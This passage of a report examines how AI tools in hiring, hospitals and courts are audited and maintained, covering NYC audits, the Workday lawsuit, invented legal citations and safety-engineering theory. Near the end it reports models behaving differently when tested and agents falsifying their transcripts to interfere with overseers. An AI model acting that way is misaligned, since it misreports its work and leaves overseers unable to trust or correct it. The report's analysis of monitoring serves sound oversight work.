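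Audits of tools that score applicants have another weakness. The law requires them to measure the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from each group score above the median, so the ratio between the groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio between their interview rates is 0.33.

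The data may not come from the employer that posts the audit. The law lets auditors pool several employers' records and use invented test data if there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's problems. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they know these problems well but also have a commercial interest.

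The audits are a particularly poor record of change. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, and some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one. Without version numbers, a reader could not tell whether a different ratio came from a different tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers' websites searched, 18 had audit reports and 13 had notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke New York City's AI hiring law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule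 human judgement. A firm whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Employers with bad results have more reason to conclude this, so the published audits may well make the tools in use look better than they are.

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department relied on complaints from applicants, most of whom could not have known they had grounds to complain.

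The department accepted most of the recommendations and has since gained a more combative commissioner and a 36-person research division. In October 2026 it proposed a rule to prevent companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which is enough to worry an employer that expects its compliance to be checked.

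### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software is still some way from a verdict. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours of his applying. He sued Workday in 2023, and he and three other named plaintiffs now allege that its tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Their legal theory, disparate impact, does not require them to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Workday denies the claims, saying that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

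Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age claims to join as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the tools from California. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and also asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

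The dispute is now largely about whether one trial can answer the question for everyone. The plaintiffs argue that Workday gave its customers the same screening technology, according to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They also say that individual lawsuits would be too costly and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday replies that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, and that the employers' recruiters make the decisions.

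Two of Workday's other arguments show why records matter. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings, reports Workday's claim that "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Of the employers the plaintiffs applied to, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs describe the same silence or rejection from both groups. The company adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. These are one side's arguments, and the judge has not ruled on them. But applicants cannot see whether a tool scored them, and nobody can calculate a selection-rate ratio for older workers without knowing applicants' ages. Unless employers record both applicants' ages and whether a tool scored them, nobody can show whether the tool is fair.

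### The employer's duties under Article 26

The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on the employer. Its list of high-risk uses covers tools for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring performance. A programmer's coding agent is normally not on the list. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require an employer that uses a listed system to do the following, besides keeping logs:

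- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider
- suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
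- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at the workplace
- tell applicants and others when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

"Authority" is probably the hardest requirement on the list to meet. If a recruiter has to write a justification every time she departs from the tool's ranking, but not when she follows it, she has a reason to follow it. An employer that takes the duty seriously would set aside time for oversight and count how often the overseers disagree with the tool. If they never disagree, either the tool is excellent or they aren't checking its results properly.

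The monitoring duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions don't cover selection rates, an employer could follow them and still miss a widening gap between groups. Many European employers also do not record applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive, so they would lack the data to calculate selection rates by ethnic group.

The duty to inform workers is modest, since the Act gives them no right to refuse the system. National law sometimes goes further, as in Germany, where works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Notice alone still has some practical value, because a warehouse worker who knows that software allocates shifts can tell a representative when the pattern looks wrong.

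### Why staff work around a faulty tool

Monitoring still depends on people mentioning what they see, and some of the best evidence on why they often don't comes from hospitals. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched nurses at nine hospitals handle everyday failures such as missing supplies. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurses fixed only the immediate problem. One nurse who ran out of clean linen for a patient's bed took some from another ward, which left that ward short.

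This was sensible from the nurse's point of view. The patient was waiting, the quick fix took a minute, and a report would have helped only other people later, if anyone read it. Tucker and Edmondson also blame qualities that hospitals usually admire. Nurses took pride in coping alone, wards had no spare time, and managers who wanted self-sufficient teams were seldom around to hear about small failures.

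Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied scanners that check whether a nurse is giving the right drug to the right patient. They found 15 kinds of workaround, with causes that included unreadable barcodes, flat batteries and weak wireless signals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead. The system then recorded a successful check even though nobody had checked the patient, so anyone monitoring its logs would have thought it was working properly.

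When an AI system raises many false alarms, staff may stop reading its alerts. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had it. The study did not examine how staff reacted, but a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times out of eight, and would have had little reason to think that others didn't already know about the false alarms. Epic later overhauled the model.

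People are more likely to report problems when reporting is quick and they can see that somebody acts on it. For a sepsis tool, the hospital could put a "this looks wrong" button on the alert itself that attaches the trace, so the nurse doesn't have to describe the case. A named person should reply within a few days, and the ward should hear what changed. Managers also have to react well to bad news. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open, supportive leadership recorded more medication errors, most likely because nurses there were less afraid to report them. Eight units is a small sample, but a hospital that rewards wards for having few reports clearly discourages staff from reporting.

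The hospital should also look for workarounds directly, since some people will never press the button. Alerts that staff dismiss within two seconds, barcodes scanned far from any bed and handwritten lists taped beside a screen are signs that the official tool is not working well for them. Someone from the maintenance team could spend one shift a month on the ward and ask the nurses to show how they actually use it.

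## Courts

In court, unlike in homes and most workplaces, each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case, and the losing side can appeal. How much these safeguards help depends on who uses the AI system. A risk score can contribute to a decision to keep someone in jail before trial, a lawyer can cite a case that a research tool invented, and a judge using such a tool can include an invented case in a binding order.

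### Revalidating a risk score

Many US courts consult a risk score when they decide on bail, and some also use one at sentencing. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Most of these scores come from simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors, including age, pending charges and earlier missed hearings. The formula stays the same while policing, court practice and the population change, so whoever is responsible for it should revalidate it every few years by comparing recent defendants' scores with what they did after release.

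*The Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) reports how well the score ranks defendants by risk, using about 165,000 Kentucky cases from 2014 and 2015. For missed hearings, the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed a hearing had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Kentucky's results were around 0.65 for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests, so the score beats chance but often ranks a pair wrongly.

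Checking only how well a risk score ranks defendants can miss drift. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates in New York City by 21%. Suppose 30% of defendants with a certain score missed a hearing before a court introduced reminders, and about 24% do afterwards. The score may rank people as accurately as before, but a judge who relies on the old 30% will overestimate the risk. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call such outdated estimates "zombie predictions". Revalidation therefore has to check the actual failure rate at each score as well as the ranking.

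The court should choose its error measures in advance, as with tests of an update. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, shows why. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not been rearrested, and found that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white ones as higher risk. The score's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

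A tool that predicts rearrest can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose that, in two groups of 1,000, a tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. If 500 people in the first group are rearrested, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40%. If 400 in the second group are rearrested, it wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, or 27%. A court that chose its measure after seeing the results could report whichever looked better.

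ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that a court could easily repeat. Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off only to people who were not rearrested. This raised the apparent two-year rearrest rate from 36% to 45%, though it did not affect the comparison of wrongly flagged defendants.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, detains 200 and releases 800, of whom 80 miss a hearing. Those 80 appear in the records as errors, but wrongful detentions do not, because nobody can observe whether the 200 detained defendants would have returned to court. If the court had released everyone, between 8% and 28% would have missed a hearing, depending on how many of those 200 came back.

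A court's record of missed hearings can improve while its decisions get worse. Suppose a court releases 800 defendants and 80 of them miss a hearing. An update to its AI system then leads the court to detain 50 more people, who are no riskier than the average released defendant. Five of them would have missed a hearing, so the number of missed hearings falls to 75 and the rate among released defendants stays at 10%. The other 45 are in jail even though they would have returned to court.

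Comparing judges can show how some detained defendants would have behaved if released. If a court assigns cases at random, two judges will see similar defendants. Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The stricter judge releases 800 defendants, of whom 80 miss a hearing, and the more lenient one releases 900, of whom 105 miss a hearing. The 100 extra releases led to 25 more missed hearings, so about 75 of those 100 people returned to court. This estimate assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, and it doesn't cover the 100 defendants whom both would detain. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used such differences between judges to study bail in New York City.

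A court can also test whether a score helps judges by providing it in randomly selected cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The score's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail. Revalidation alone would not have shown this, because it tests the formula and not how judges use it.

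### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and people without lawyers use language models to find precedents and draft arguments. The models sometimes invent a case, or a quotation from a real one. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known public record of these errors. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

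Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions, partly from tips. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and he also includes some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. His collection therefore misses invented cases that nobody noticed and those that the judge noticed but did not mention. The total also includes decisions in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

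The trend in cases is less clear than the total. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be right if cases peaked early in the year. As with other incident records, late reports and fading attention may also make the recent figures too low.

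National counts depend on the definition too. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of the 25, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could produce, so not all of these cases are about citations.

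The biggest gap for maintenance is that the records rarely identify the tool. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name one, and a provider cannot fix a fault if nobody has identified the product. The omission matters because updates do not reliably help. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of ChatGPT's free models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but results got significantly worse with GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case. Newer models may do better, but in the same test, newer models cited more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

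Specialist legal AI tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which leading legal research tools did so at rates of 17% to 33%.

### What checking and sanctions catch

Looking up each citation catches only cases that don't exist. Legal Reader summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. A checker can catch a false quotation only by searching the judgment for the words, and catching a misdescription takes far longer because the checker has to read and understand the judgment.

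Asking the model to correct its own work is a poor substitute for checking it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the court called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims that relied on them.

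Courts punish some of the errors that come to light. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction, and where there was a payment, the median was $3,000. In Canada, 42% of recorded cases ended in a warning, 35% in no recorded sanction and 23% in a severe sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Similar conduct can lead to different results. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that a US appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of faulty citations and wanted a penalty.

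Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly. This policy is sensible because it rewards disclosure while the other side can still correct its argument. It is less useful for people without lawyers, who may not know that a fluent answer can contain an invented case. Fining one of them is unlikely to warn the next, who has probably never heard of the fine.

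### Two judges who withdrew their orders

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that AI tools had introduced. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. Defence lawyers listed apparent mistakes on 22 July, and he removed the opinion from the public record. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers, and that an early draft had gone out by mistake before the usual review.

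Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced it three days later, after the state objected, and at first described the errors as "clerical". Wingate (2025) told the head of the courts' administrative office that a clerk had drafted the original order with the AI tool Perplexity and that it had been issued without review.

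The replacement still cited an appeals court decision that does not exist, and Wingate's later injunction incorporated the replacement by reference. According to the opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the citation came to light at the hearing of the state's appeal on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months after the correction.

On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take the case. The court objected that Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, according to Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). It also found his legal reasoning wrong, so the invented material was not the only ground for its decision.

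Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach a printed copy of each cited case. This is a good fix because a case that doesn't exist can't be printed. But he described it as a check on drafts, and the order that most needed checking was already in force.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge admitted using ChatGPT for an order that cited two nonexistent cases. A judge can also pass on a party's error. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California appeals court reprimanded a judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied.

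Nobody knows how many AI-assisted orders are sound. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, asked a random sample of 502 federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied. Over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Judges who use AI and worry about criticism may have been less willing to answer.

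### The rules for judges

US federal courts received interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate replaced his order. The courts declined to publish it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it for the Senate. It warns judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. By September 2026 the task force behind the guidance had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying Reuters. Meanwhile, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy.

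In the UK, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary updated its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. The statement covers how judges use AI, who governs that use and what safeguards apply. The judiciary's 2025 guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue. It does not generally require them to describe their preparatory research, so a party may never learn that a judge used AI.

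The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software for purely administrative work, such as translating documents or removing names from them, and a lawyer's own research tools are normally outside that category. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. In practice, this right probably depends on the high-risk rules, which start to apply to courts in December 2027.

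In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and scheduled hearings for January 2026. It remains a proposal, and Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rulemaking. The rule would not govern lawyers' briefs or judges' drafts. It would do little about risk scores, because most of the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings.

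### What a party needs to contest a decision

A party can challenge an AI-assisted decision only if the court keeps a record of how the system contributed. General logging practice covers much of that record, but a court also has to record the judge's reasons.

| Record | Risk score | Judge's research or drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The formula, weights and cut-offs in force that day | The product and model, as far as the supplier identifies them |
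| Input | Each answer, with the document it came from | The question and any documents supplied |
| Output | The score and recommendation as the judge saw them | The text the tool returned, before anyone edited it |
| Human reasons | Why the judge followed or rejected the recommendation | The published reasons, with every authority checked |

The inputs to a risk score are often the easiest part to contest. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer among the inputs, but could not show how much it affected his score because the company kept the weights secret. With the formula, anyone could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score in minutes.

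In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing even though the vendor keeps the formula secret, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change, but the warning does not help a defendant find an error in the score. The factors and weights of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, are public, which suggests that a usable score need not be secret. If a vendor does have a real secret to protect, a judge can order the vendor to show the formula to the defendant's expert under a duty of confidentiality, as courts do in commercial disputes.

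The need for confidential deliberation is a stronger objection. Judges need to test bad ideas with a clerk without either party reading about it, and a judge's questions to a research tool may reveal as much as a conversation with a clerk. A risk score, however, is information about the defendant from outside the judge's chambers, so the defendant should receive all of it. For research and drafting tools, a reasonable compromise would be to disclose which tool the judge used and for what, but keep the questions and answers under seal. An appeals court could unseal them if a party pointed to a specific sign of a problem, such as a citation that nobody can find.

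Courts should also keep withdrawn orders public. Neals and Wingate removed theirs from public view because they feared that someone, perhaps a person without a lawyer, would cite them. Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges to restore the originals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A large "withdrawn" stamp on every page would address the judges' concern and preserve the evidence.

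### Appeal as a safety monitor

The opposing side found the original errors in both of the 2025 federal cases. One was a state government and the other was a defendant in a securities lawsuit, so both could pay people to check an order line by line. Speakers at a Stanford conference that Saxena covered said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer is much less likely to notice that the judge has relied on an invented case.

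People with little money can sometimes still appeal. In the federal appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the previous year, InternetUA reports. But they still have to find the error and explain why it matters. Many defendants who plead guilty also give up most of their right to appeal. In July 2026 a federal appeals court enforced such a waiver in a case unrelated to AI because it found no obvious and egregious error, according to a summary on Justia. A mistaken risk score would often not meet that standard.

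Appeals are also slow. Someone wrongly detained for three weeks may be free before an appeals court reads the file. By then, a faulty tool may have affected hundreds of other decisions. The appeals court corrects only the decision under appeal, and has no routine way to find the others or to tell the tool's provider what went wrong.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 AI-assisted decisions contain a serious error, that the losing side appeals in 100 of the 1,000 regardless of whether there is an error, and that appeals judges notice half the errors they see. The appeals would reveal about two errors. Equally careful reviewers who checked 100 decisions at random would also find about two, but they could finish within weeks. Their sample would also include the cases of people who cannot appeal, and the court could use the result to estimate the error rate across all 1,000 decisions.

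A court could start by checking every citation and quotation in a monthly sample of orders against the original judgments. Staff outside the judge's chambers should do this and report errors to the judge in time to correct the order. The Administrative Office of the US Courts told the Senate that the federal courts do not currently systematically track even the cases in which judges act against suspected AI errors in filings.

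## How far the comparison with maintenance holds

Inspection, repair and recall are borrowed from machine maintenance, where they work because machines have properties that AI systems only partly share. A mechanic who maintains a car's brakes has a specification, such as a minimum pad thickness of 3 millimetres. She also knows that pads fail because friction wears them down, say by at most 1 millimetre every 5,000 kilometres. If she inspects the car every 15,000 kilometres, a pad can lose up to 3 millimetres between visits, so she replaces any pad thinner than 6 millimetres. The replacement is the same as the old pad was when new, and fitting it doesn't affect unrelated parts such as the headlights.

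A mechanic needs the specification to tell a worn brake pad from a sound one, the rate of wear to decide how often to inspect it, and standard spares to be confident that a repair will work.

### How software ages

Software doesn't wear out through friction, but it still gets worse with age. Parnas gives two causes in his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*. One is "lack of movement", when owners leave a program alone while people's needs change. His first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The other is "ignorant surgery", when people change a program without understanding the idea behind its design. After many such changes, nobody understands the program, and repairs start to add faults. In the industry's early years, observers documented systems in which each corrected error introduced more than one new error on average.

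AI systems age when nobody updates them and when people change them without understanding how they were designed. An office assistant that still applies last year's spending limit suffers from the first problem, called "lack of movement". Standing instructions that several people have patched are vulnerable to "ignorant surgery", in which a change has effects that the person making it didn't foresee. For example, when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's answers, the code it wrote also became slightly worse.

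Parnas's main remedy is to predict what will change and confine it to a small part of the program. A firm can do this with the software around a model. For example, if the spending limit is in one settings file that the tool-call checker reads, the firm can update it by editing one number. The firm can't do this inside the model, because no engineer decided where in the weights to store a particular behavior. Parnas's other advice applies easily to AI systems. He wants someone responsible for the product's long-term future to review every design, with the power to veto quick changes that will cause problems later. He also wants owners to set aside money to replace the product.

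### Why complex systems fail

Parnas describes decline inside one product, but many accidents involve several parts that each work tolerably well. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the near disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions on an assembly line are linear, so a stoppage in the middle has predictable effects. Interactions in a nuclear plant are complex and can surprise the operators. *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ, defines coupling as tight when a process must finish within a certain time once it has started. Perrow holds that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a major accident. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the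 system's design, even if they are rare.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argue that AI systems will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. But people can loosen coupling. Perrow's own example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were feasible. Railway did something similar when it put a 48-hour delay on every deletion. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which proposes a systems approach instead, calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic". Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, relay another objection, that an inevitable accident matters little in practice if it is likely to happen long after the system has gone out of use.

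Perrow's warning about safeguards is more useful to an AI operator than his prediction. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In a much milder case, Waymo's confirmation checks added to the traffic jams during San Francisco's power cut. A firm that adds a monitor after each incident should therefore test what happens when the monitor fails or is overloaded.

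In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that a complex system always contains flaws that are harmless alone, and that it keeps running because people and backup systems compensate for them. The invented leak of the salary file fits this description because it required several such flaws at once. Cook concludes that naming one root cause is fundamentally wrong. He is right in the case of the leak, but a firm can still ask which repair would prevent the most future cases.

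Cook also argues that people keep systems safe by continuously adapting to changing conditions, which makes a good safety record easy to misread. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong each month and staff catch 19 of them. A manager who sees one error in 1,000 may decide that the checks are unnecessary, but without them all 20 errors would get through. Before cutting the checks, the firm needs to count the mistakes that staff correct as well as those they miss.

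### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her lessons to AI. Whoever controls a process, whether a person, a program or both together, needs four things:

- a goal that includes the safety limits
- a way to act on the process
- a way to observe its state
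- an accurate model of how it behaves

Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for the harm a false accusation does to a family. The software could have been running as designed all that time, and a maintenance check for that alone would have found no fault.

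Leveson found that nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Maintenance that only restores the original design would preserve such a flaw. She also argues that systems tend to move towards higher risk, and that operators can watch for this with leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident happens. For the office assistant, a leading indicator might be the time staff spend on each approval. If the typical time falls from 20 seconds to 3, people have probably stopped reading, even if no bad message has gone out yet.

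Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related process, practical drift, in which people gradually depart from written procedures because their own way is quicker. This may cause no problems until an emergency requires everyone to follow the procedure. Staff can rehearse the manual fallback, as they might in an emergency call centre, to check that they still know how to use it.

### Where an AI system differs from a machine

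No one can fully specify "answer my email sensibly", but a firm can list a few things that must never happen, such as a personnel file leaving the firm. Leveson's method takes this approach: it identifies hazardous states and turns them into limits on design and operation. A firm can design permissions, alarms and tests from these limits, but can't use them to judge whether an ordinary reply is any good. Inspection therefore works much better for forbidden actions than for general quality.

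Repairing a model is also more likely to cause problems elsewhere than replacing a brake pad, since retraining it to fix one answer can break others. It still makes sense to test old abilities after each repair and to choose the narrowest repair available. For example, withdrawing the assistant's permission to send outside mail has more predictable effects than training the model to be discreet.

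Attackers search for inputs that make an AI system fail, whereas a pump bearing wears at the same rate whether or not anyone has studied it. A failure rate measured in last month's ordinary use may become useless the day someone publishes a reliable attack, so routine inspection at fixed intervals is weak protection. Computer security already deals with deliberate attacks, and its practices of limiting access and patching promptly apply better to AI systems than a timetable based on wear.

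People and AI systems can also change their behaviour when they know that someone is checking. Dobbe warns that behaviour may change in anticipation of an audit, and recommends making audits non-punitive. Nurses who scanned spare barcodes produced a perfect record of checks that never took place. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. An agent may even interfere with the information its overseers receive. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, describes this danger as distinctive of AI. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts interfered in this way on a small scale. Random samples of live work and logs that the agent cannot edit are therefore much stronger evidence than scheduled tests with familiar questions.

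Finally, AI versions may not last long enough to build up a failure record. Suppose 1,000 pumps of one design run for 20 years, and each pump has a serious fault once every 1,000 years on average. The owners will see about 20 failures and learn the pattern. If 1,000 firms use one version of an AI system for six months, and the fault is equally rare, the expected number of failures is 0.5. There is a 61% chance that the firms will stop using the version before the fault appears, and the next version may have the same fault. Cook makes a similar point about technology in general, that several changes may occur before a rare accident, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

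Heavy use partly makes up for the short time each version is in service. A popular chatbot may have more conversations in a week than a specialised machine performs operations in a decade, so common faults show up quickly. Harms that build up slowly still take time to appear, because a million conversations in one day don't show the effects of a year of dependence. The operator can at least keep records that stay useful after a version is replaced. A note that "version 3.2 makes scheduling errors" is little help in testing later models, but any of them can be tested against "the calendar service timed out and the assistant treated it as empty".

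### A thousand copies of one fault

Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and their failures are independent. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day

More than five machines will fail on the same day only about once in four and a half years, so a small repair crew and five spares would almost always be enough.

Now suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI system share a fault, and that an input that triggers it reaches all of them on 0.1% of days. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together about once every three years, with no failures in between. Five spares would be little help, especially if they were copies of the same system.

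A shared fault also makes a clean trial less informative. If 100 independent machines run for 30 days without failing, the owner has 3,000 days of evidence and, by the rule of three, the upper bound on each machine's daily failure rate is 0.1%. If the copies share a fault and receive the same inputs, the owner has only 30 separate days of evidence, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, because copies have different instructions, tools and users. Physical machines can share design faults too. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators grounded the whole fleet instead of inspecting each plane for wear. This is the right comparison for a shared fault in AI, and responding the same way requires a list of every place where the system is running. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a provider that hosts the model can repair every copy at once. But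 a bad update can also reach everyone at once, which is a reason to release updates in stages.

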